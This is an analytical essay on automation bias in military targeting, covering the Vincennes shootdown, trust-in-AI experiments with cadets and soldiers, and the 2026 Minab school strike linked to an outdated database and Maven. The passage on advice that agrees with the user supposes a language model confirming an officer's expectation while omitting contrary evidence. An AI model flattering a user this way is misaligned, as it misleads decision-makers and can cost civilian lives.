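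The crew therefore ignored or misread correct numbers, but they did not reject a correct identification of the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. But Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The crew also believed one false reading from a machine because it fitted the attack they expected. That expectation led to both errors, and the crew's general trust in machines had little to do with them.

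### Stress, screens or command?

The Vincennes crew's memories differed so much from the recordings that Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. One of them suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of the story rejects data that doesn't fit. Fogarty accepted much of this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, he concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role".

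A nearby frigate, USS Sides, provides a rough comparison. Two of its sailors judged that the aircraft was carrying pilgrims to Mecca, and their captain decided it was no threat. Sides wasn't in the gun battle, which supports the stress explanation. But the aircraft wasn't flying towards Sides either, and the frigate's captain didn't have to decide whether to fire.

Nobody measured the crew's stress, and the medical team arrived after the formal hearings had ended. Some of the errors may also be errors of memory. Several sailors remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the recordings show the aircraft at that height only after the missiles had hit it and it was falling. Faulty memory can't easily explain all the errors, because several people also remembered hearing about a descent before the launch.

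The displays made a mistake harder to catch. The four large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched couldn't show altitude, so someone had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen.

The airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131, which may have added to the confusion. About two minutes before the launch, an operator briefly selected 4474, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Mixing up the two aircraft could explain the false speed of 445 knots, but not the false altitude, since the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet.

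Command arrangements mattered too. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought this weakened the crew because it left an inexperienced officer in a job that should have provided a second check. Rogers also preferred spoken reports to reading the displays because he thought his operators were better trained to read them. Three other sailors supported the report of a descent, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that view on their own. The Patriot crews of 2003 also had matching reports of missiles that might not have been independent.

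The reviewers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably wasn't decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still closing on the ship and ignoring its warnings. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis.

Stress plausibly explains why one sailor misread a number. The screens and the chain of spoken reports better explain why nobody corrected him, and a navy can change those even though it can't eliminate fear. The Pentagon disciplined no one, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, it promised to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

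### 236 cadets and 702 civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the wings and tail. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians who had done the same task in 2022, all of whom had attended university and were no older than 25. The civilians were part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that Horowitz and Kahn describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

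Survey participants started with five untimed practice rounds. In the ten rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They read either that this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that its testing and training were still under way. The researchers randomized the type of adviser, the description and whether the advice was correct.

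| | Civilians | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 23% | 14% |
| Automation bias (followed wrong AI advice) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Algorithm aversion (did not follow correct AI advice) | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Predicted automation bias when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The paper's text puts the switching rates much lower than its table does, at 11.6% for civilians and 6.5% for cadets, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The text may count only some changes, such as those towards the advice, but this is a guess. The table's rates are safer to quote because the paper gives the number of rounds behind them. Horowitz and Kahn also report 23% for all 9,000 adults.

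The two sets of figures for automation bias differ because one seems to include every round with AI advice, while the other includes only rounds where the advice was wrong. The 3.9% is 20 out of 516 rounds. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so we would expect about 524 easier rounds with advice, right or wrong, which is close to 516. The advice was wrong about half the time, so the rates roughly double, to 18.2% and 8.3%, when the researchers count only rounds with wrong advice and adjust for differences such as age, sex and skill.

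The aversion figures are less informative than they look, because many cadets who kept their first answer would already have been right. If the AI's advice was correct in half of the 516 rounds, it was correct in about 258, and cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, about 200 of the 229 already agreed with the AI. That leaves about 60 rounds in which a cadet needed correcting, and cadets refused the correct advice in about 30 of them.

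The same calculation for civilians gives about 300 refusals out of 380, so the cadets may have been less averse, although the paper finds no difference. These numbers are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they are still a good reason not to quote 44% as the share of good advice that cadets rejected.

### Trust in a well-tested adviser

Cadets switched more often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested than when testing was unfinished (8.5% of rounds against 4.6%, by the text's lower measure). Civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to cadets.

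Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust is well calibrated, and trusting the description is sensible if it's true. In the experiment, though, the adviser described as "extensively tested" was no more likely to be right. An officer with the same habit could be misled by a supplier who calls a prototype battle-ready.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. They measured background with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. Their model predicts that people with the least background would switch their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

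The curve is plausible, but its upper end is based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly. Some of the AI's advice was also right, so switching was not always an error. People who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right, which makes sense because people who are bad at a task have more reason to take advice.

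A reliable system can also make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This makes sense because someone who checks a nearly perfect system almost never finds an error.

Suppose a program is wrong once in 100 answers and its users accept 90% of its mistakes, so they make 0.9 errors per 100 answers. Another program is wrong 20 times in 100, but its warier users accept only 30% of its mistakes, so they make six errors. The first program is much safer until its accuracy falls, for example in the first snow of a war, and its users keep trusting it as much as before. If it is then wrong 30 times in 100, they make 27 errors.

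### Experiments with soldiers and trainee officers

The largest military experiment on trust in AI found that people trusted AI less than they trusted other people. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system, tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, and published the results as *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026).

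*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was largest when the expected harm to civilians was high, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

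Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reprints the abstract, which describes this as "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". But approving fewer strikes is a mistake only if the strikes were justified. The participants may have been right to be cautious about the software and too trusting of the human officers. One of Schneier's readers, citing the full paper, noted that people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, so emotion can affect a decision whatever the source of the advice.

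The result seems to conflict with the 20-second checks in Gaza that some Israeli officers described. Both could be accurate, because participants in a study have no quota to meet and know that researchers will examine their answers.

A smaller Australian study found that advice made no clear difference. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers act as gunners protecting a patrol. The trainees watched 12 short videos of a stranger approaching and could click a mouse to shoot. The rules allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some videos had labels like those an AI would add, and some of those labels were wrong.

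In one set of sharper videos, the published estimates imply that the trainees made the right choice about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when he had a camera. This assumes the researchers used the standard logit model for such data. Correct labels might have prevented many of these mistakes, but the study found no significant effect from correct or incorrect labels.

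Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes, partly because the instructions warned them that labels could be wrong. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect. Its margin of error allows for a change of about ten percentage points in close decisions.

Professional experience may increase aversion to algorithms. Collins's *Algorithm aversion* quotes a 2019 study in which professional forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Those forecasters weren't soldiers, but the finding is a reason to test experienced commanders as well as students.

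### What a survey can tell us about combat

None of these experiments put participants in danger. A ten-second countdown limits how long people can think, but it doesn't frighten them or deprive them of sleep. The cadets received a small amount of course credit for taking part, whatever they answered. They also identified one aircraft at a time, while Rogers was directing a gun battle with one gun jammed and his ship heeling over in a hard turn.

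Most of the participants were also too junior to represent commanders. A cadet identifies an aircraft alone, but a commander usually hears about it from several people who have already interpreted the data. The experiments can't reproduce what happened on the Vincennes, where a false report reached the captain through an adviser he had good reason to trust.

Participants in the aircraft task gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which probably made them more inclined to stick to that answer. An analyst using Maven often sees the software's label first, so these experiments may underestimate automation bias in real targeting. The AI was also right only about half the time, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. Participants didn't know this, but ignoring all the advice would not have made them less accurate on average.

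Another weakness in the comparison between cadets and civilians is that the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter much, since recognising a wing shape requires no knowledge of AI and most people still know little about it. That argument is sound for the task itself but weaker for attitudes to AI advice, which could have changed a lot in three years. The groups also differed in nationality and in how they came to take part.

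These experiments can still show how a change in wording or display affects people, but they are poor evidence of how often a commander under fire would follow bad advice. A better study would put complete crews in a simulator after a night without sleep, give them a second emergency and feed them some false data. Crist made a similar suggestion in 1988, that the Navy include the effects of stress on people in its battle simulations.

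### Advice that agrees with the user

Language models could make it easier for commanders to interpret evidence to fit what they expect. The models often agree with a user's stated opinion, partly because developers train them on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A chatbot's summary may therefore depend on how a captain asks for it, unlike a radar readout, which gives the same altitude whatever the captain believes.

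Suppose an officer types, "Confirm that this aircraft is an F-14 starting its attack." The model might list the military code, the unanswered warnings and the nearby battle, but omit that the aircraft is climbing. Each fact would be accurate, but the officer would become more certain without learning anything new. A neutral question, such as "What could this aircraft be?", would steer the model less. A frightened officer is unlikely to remember to ask it that way, so the software should always list the strongest evidence against the leading explanation.

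This danger is an inference from how chatbots behave elsewhere, and none of the military experiments here tested it. Human subordinates can also tell a commander what the commander expects to hear. An army could test staff and software by giving them the same evidence with different hints about the commander's opinion, then comparing how much their answers change.

### Loss of skill

People may lose the ability to judge a case themselves if software always does it for them. Dobos and colleagues discuss a version of this, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. On this view, ethical judgment is a skill that needs practice, so soldiers who let software decide whether someone is a threat will be less able to judge for themselves when the software fails. They may have the same difficulty after they leave the forces. The argument is reasonable, but Dobos and colleagues offer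 no measurements of soldiers losing this skill.

Handing a task to a machine can be the safer choice. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) points out that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick when a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier, because the computer controls the aircraft more safely than they would. She argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security unless the person can add something.

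The catapult launch is a narrow task that engineers can test thousands of times. Judging whether a stranger means harm is much less predictable, so an army has more reason to preserve that skill. It could have analysts do some of their cases without software and score the results. If their accuracy fell from year to year, the army would know before it had to rely on their unaided judgment.

### Does training or a better display help?

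The main evidence for training is the difference between cadets and civilians. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents this difference as a result of training, but the researchers never assigned anyone to a course. West Point may admit people who are already careful, or cadets may be better at identifying aircraft and more confident in their answers. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only crudely.

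Once the analysis accounted for the other differences, background in AI also did not predict who followed wrong advice. This counts against the idea that teaching cadets about AI was the main cause, though military training in general may still have helped. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". An academy could test a course by teaching it to a random half of a class this term and the other half next term, and comparing the two groups before the second half takes it.

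Better evidence supports changing what people see. The Israeli experiments found that extra detail about the source data removed the gap between AI and human advice. But a feature that increases approval of good recommendations could also increase approval of bad ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. A useful test would therefore include strikes that participants should reject.

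Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. An army should be careful with this finding. A planner who can change a supply estimate by 5% may be more willing to use it, but letting a crew adjust an aircraft's reported altitude would give them a new way to repeat the Vincennes error.

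The easiest change would be to have analysts record their own judgment before they see the software's answer, as the participants in the aircraft task did. A crew facing a missile may not have time for this. When time is short, the crew could assign one person only to read the raw numbers aloud, and keep that person out of the discussion about what the aircraft is. On the Vincennes, that person would have read out a higher altitude each time.

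## What went wrong in the strike on the Minab school?

In the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, the error was in the US military's target database, which still listed the school as a military building. On the USS Vincennes, by contrast, the ship's computer had the airliner's correct altitude.

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Airwars (2026) lists at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The toll was 168 in early Iranian reports, but the county prosecutor later counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. The school had just announced it was closing because of the war, but many parents said they had half an hour or less to collect their children. A teacher who survived said the second missile came less than a minute after the first.

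The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Most of what we know about the causes comes from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry to journalists. Bloomberg has reported the most detail, in two investigations that the Los Angeles Times also published. The two investigations are consistent, but they may share some sources.

### From naval compound to school

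The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military.

| When | What happened | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between 2013 and 2017 | Walls and new entrances separate the school from the compound | Satellite images |
| 2018 | A picture shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | Satellite image |
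| 2019 | A US analyst notes changes at the site in a tool with no link to the main target database | Unnamed officials |
| Following years | Reviewers look at the building several more times, and nobody updates the database | Unnamed officials |
| Before the war | The site enters Maven as a Guard facility and becomes a recommended first-day target | Unnamed officials |
| 28 February 2026 | Two missiles hit the school | Witnesses, unnamed officials, UN investigators |

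Accounts differ on what the analyst noted in 2019. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* reports that the analyst remarked on changes at the site. It adds that The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. The difference matters because a note that the building was probably a school should have led someone to remove the target, while a note about a new wall might not have.

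The New York Times found that targeting officials were using imagery that nobody had updated in seven years, and The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* says that this imagery did not show the school. But a seven-year-old picture would date from early 2019, after the commercial image with the football pitch. Either the military's picture was older than reported, or it showed the school and nobody recognised it. In the second case, a newer picture would have helped only if someone had compared it with an old one or looked at it more carefully.

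### Why the database matters

The Pentagon's main target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to enter updates by hand. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still describes it as the national database for all target and no-strike lists. One wrong entry could therefore both make the school a possible target and keep it off the no-strike lists.

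GAO wrote in 2020 that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and was "unable to meet current needs". The Pentagon is replacing it with MARS, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, which automates more of the updating. The military now uses both, but the move to MARS is years behind schedule, and the authoritative targeting data still come from MIDB.

Delivering MARS on time might not have saved the school, because MARS may not have been connected to the tool that held the analyst's note. People familiar with the systems told Bloomberg that at least two tools for recording remarks on imagery have historically had no connection to the official database. Unless someone builds that connection, a faster database will still contain the wrong entry.

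The military already knew that its records went out of date. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some targeting data for places such as Syria were 10 or 20 years old, and that staff worked double shifts and weekends to update them by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies began updating several thousand old targets there. Updating the critical ones took more than a year, so nobody could have done the same for Iran in the last days before a war.

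### What officials said about the inquiry

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* described many small failures rather than a single disastrous decision. They said that in the final days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack. That demand left less time to finalize the target list. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds.

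US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the attack, put the Guard's navy high on its list because that navy can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old label. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets and judging how each target served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of this work in several minutes. Nobody has published how staff used to do it. Little was lost if they mostly copied data between programs, but if they looked up each site, the military lost a check that it may not have known about.

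Some Centcom personnel also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. The officials called this an overreliance on AI. It is automation bias caused by a missing warning, a form of the bias that the experiments with cadets did not measure.

The officials also pointed to cuts in the teams that work to reduce civilian harm. The Pentagon had built up this work after a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the programme, launched in 2022, called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had cut several such teams by about 90% overall, to fewer than 20 people, and that Centcom's team went from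 ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site, which the officials blamed partly on the cuts and partly on a separate decision to keep the team out of planning.

### Human error or reliance on AI?

Less than three weeks after the strike, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) offered a competing explanation. It cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who said that the people who compile target lists had missed subtle changes in satellite pictures and public information about the school. On this account, AI might have prevented the strike, since software can compare pictures pixel by pixel and read far more documents than a person can. Military AI mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years.

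This explanation is right about where the error began. The naval facility label came from the old entry, not from an AI model, and could have put the building on a target list drawn up by hand. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, reached the same view. He told Military Times that the missiles "almost definitely" struck the coordinates they had been given, though he had no inside knowledge.

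But Albergotti's sources spoke a month before the investigating general submitted his report, and were explaining how the military normally works. They could not say whether anyone had asked for a computer comparison of the pictures. If nobody did, the fact that a tool might have caught the error does not defend the way the military used AI. Albergotti also quotes Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, warning that people may come to rely too much on machine outputs and cut short their own review, which is close to what the inquiry's officials later described.

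The two explanations cover different stages. People left the wrong entry in the database. Software then helped move that entry quickly into an attack plan, and some of the people who could have questioned it thought the software was checking it.

CNN's sources put more of the blame on senior commanders. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, officials told CNN that commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets in Iran for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. If so, the decision to go ahead matters more than anything the staff believed about Maven. Both reports could be true, since a warning that a commander dismisses may never reach staff who trust what Maven shows them. Both rely on unnamed officials, who may want to protect their own part of the organisation.

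Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of what goes into Maven. They added that users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract promises.

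Nothing public contradicts Palantir's statement, but it addresses a narrower question than the inquiry raised. A program can do everything its contract requires and still give its users the impression that it has checked the data. Several former senior officers work for Palantir, and some of them keep the software running inside Centcom's headquarters in Tampa. They may have been well placed to correct the staff's belief, but there is no report of whether they knew about it.

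### The UN mission's finding

The missiles that hit the Minab school probably worked as designed. The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a group of experts that reports to the UN Human Rights Council, published its findings on 17 September 2026. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. An earlier investigation by Amnesty International (2026) similarly found that the attack directly struck the school and 12 other structures in the compound next door.

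The mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, based on its finding that the United States had acted recklessly. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission as saying that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and went ahead.

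The failure to verify is well supported, since the school was easy to identify and had its own website. Awareness of the risk is much harder to establish from outside. CNN's account of ignored warnings would support it. Bloomberg's account of staff who thought Maven would catch old data suggests that those staff, at least, were unaware, because people who believe a check has taken place may not know they are running a risk. The mission had no access to the Pentagon's inquiry, and the United States did not answer its questions. In a passage quoted by Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the mission cites civil society organisations for the view that outdated intelligence was the most likely explanation, so the mission relied partly on other outsiders on this point.

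Lawyers also disagree about the result. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) finds the mission's analysis unconvincing, while expressing no doubt that the United States committed war crimes in this conflict. The White House called the Human Rights Council's work "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility. Neither offered another explanation of the strike in the statements Gulf News quotes.

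The UN report and Bloomberg give different accounts of the target. The UN mission said that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not properly verified it. Officials cited by Bloomberg described the site as a naval facility that came from the database. The compound could have been on the list for years and moved up it because of a report about the commander. That would help to explain the hurry, because the commander could leave. It would also mean that two facts had gone unverified. Only the inquiry's records can show whether this is what happened.

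### What is known about Claude

Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven before the war. The Pentagon broke with the company only the day before the strike, and Anthropic had to keep supplying the model temporarily, so Claude was probably still running in Maven when the missiles hit.

Reports differ on Claude's role. Military Times says Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising relevant documents, and reports that language models are far from being able to make targeting decisions.

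No published evidence connects Claude to the Minab target. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, the model had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). If Claude was used, its effect would depend on the task. An accurate summary of the site's file would have repeated the old label. A ranking could have moved the site up the list. A legal justification would have started from a false fact, but drafting one would also have been a natural time to ask what the building was now used for. If Maven kept logs of users' prompts and the model's responses, investigators could quickly find out whether Claude was used and for which task.

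More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a person had then verified the target. Military Times reported later that month that the lawmakers were still waiting for an official explanation.

### Which check would have stopped the strike?

The accounts describe seven points at which someone could have caught the error.

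If the analyst's tool had been linked to MIDB, the 2019 note would at least have appeared beside the target. This would probably have been enough if the note mentioned a school. It would also have been the easiest correction, because it came seven years before anyone was under time pressure.

Each of the later reviewers could have updated the entry, and several had the chance. We don't know what they were asked to look for. A reviewer who only had to confirm that a building still stood at those coordinates would have been correct to answer "yes". If the reviewers had clearly been required to check what the building was used for, one of them would probably have noticed the playground.

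If CNN's sources are right and the school's entry carried a warning about old data, commanders would have spared the school by holding back every target with such a warning. That might also have removed much of the first day's list, which would explain why they were tempted to ignore the warnings. They could still have put the flagged sites at the end of the queue for a second look.

**Target vetting.** Once a command has a target list, its commander can order another review of the intelligence behind it, including new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. The doctrine makes this review optional, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Bloomberg reports that Centcom did vet targets before the war. If that vetting included the school, it failed, and the inquiry should explain why. Otherwise,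 proper vetting would probably have stopped the strike.

People normally review targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti, but this check can miss changes to a site. A reviewer with only the database entry and one picture would see a walled building beside a naval base, as expected, and would need an older picture to know that the wall was new.

Officials cited by Bloomberg could not say whether a review by the civilian-harm team would have raised doubts. The team's methods suit the case well, since a map of civilian life around the base should have included a school less than 100 yards away. The team also looked for less dangerous ways to strike. Even with the wrong label, a night attack would probably have hit an empty building, though planners who wanted surprise may have had little choice about when to strike.

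**A search of public sources** was the check most likely to work. The school was active on social media and appeared in a scan of Iranian business listings. An analyst who typed the location into a search engine would very likely have found it.

Lack of time is a poor excuse for skipping that search. If it takes 15 minutes to look up a site and compare an old picture with a new one, checking 1,000 targets takes 250 hours. Centcom's original civilian-harm team of ten could have done that in just over three eight-hour days, while the one remaining member would have needed more than six working weeks.

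The seven checks gave less protection than seven independent checks would have, because most started from the same database entry or the same old pictures. Another reviewer with the same file would therefore have added little. The public search and the map of civilian life were the most valuable checks because they used different information.

### How the five conditions apply

The main problem was poor information. The record was out of date, and it contradicted both the analyst's note and the school's website. No published account suggests that any software compared the three.

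There is also good evidence that the planners were under time pressure, though it comes from unnamed officials. No report describes fear or exhaustion among them. The United States and Israel chose the day this war began, so they largely created the shortage of time themselves, unlike the captain of the Vincennes, who had minutes to decide whether an aircraft was about to attack him.

Nobody has shown a software bug, such as one that changed the site's label or hid a warning. But the missing link between the databases is a fault in the larger system. It resembles the known hazards in the Patriot case, because GAO had criticised the database six years before the strike.

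No one has shown that commercial pressure played a part either. The Pentagon made Maven central to its operations within about a year, and Palantir gained from that. But no document or witness has connected a sales claim to the staff's belief that Maven would flag old data. Training slides or a sales presentation promising this feature would be evidence of a connection.

The evidence does not show that Iran deceived the Americans about the school. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), the journalist Banafsheh Zand argues that the school served children of Guard navy personnel and that its location shows how Iran uses civilians as shields. The UN mission found no evidence that anyone used the school for military purposes. Even if Iran had put the school there as a shield, this would not explain the strike, because human shields deter an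 attack only if the attacker knows they are there. Iran did nothing to hide the school, and the Americans who planned the attack apparently did not know it was there.

Zand also questioned the death toll and asked what 65 boys were doing in a girls' school. According to reports that Airwars collected, the school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs. Airwars has since identified the dead by name.

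### An unpublished report and a new check

In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Centcom. The general submitted the report in April, according to Bloomberg's source, and Centcom was still reviewing it in June. An official told CNN that the delay was due to the need to look further into mistakes going back years. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a demand from Congress on 13 July. The next day, President Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. By September, officials involved in the inquiry were saying it had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

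An outside general was chosen to make the inquiry independent, but Centcom, which carried out the strike, has been reviewing the report and controlling access to it. CNN's sources said that Centcom had "locked down" the interviews, so that only a few officers could read them while others were still launching strikes on Iran. The Defense Intelligence Agency would normally also have reviewed the strike in detail, using all the available intelligence, but as of early July nobody had ordered it to. One source said that the agency's review could not run at the same time as the independent investigation. Another said that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when the agency's assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted the president. Without that review, commanders who were still choosing targets from the same database had less chance to learn from the mistake.

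Palantir has meanwhile changed Maven. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the software now rechecks the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. It has already caught some anomalies, the person said. Before the strike, some Centcom staff had wrongly believed that Maven already did something close to this. The Pentagon also introduced a project in June that uses AI agents in a similar way.

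These checks are sensible, but no one has published figures on how many bad entries they catch or how many good ones they flag. It is also unclear whether the new feature reads public websites or the tool that held the 2019 note. If it reads only MIDB and other sources with the same old label, it would find no inconsistency in a case like Minab. The feature also gives staff more reason to assume that the software has checked everything, which makes its misses more dangerous.

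Centcom could measure this in peacetime. It could mix the old entries for 100 sites known to have changed use, such as bases that are now schools or warehouses, into a practice list with 900 correct entries. Running the list through Maven would show how many of the 100 outdated entries the software finds. Giving the same list to a targeting team, with and without the software's flags, would show whether people still look for the outdated entries it misses.
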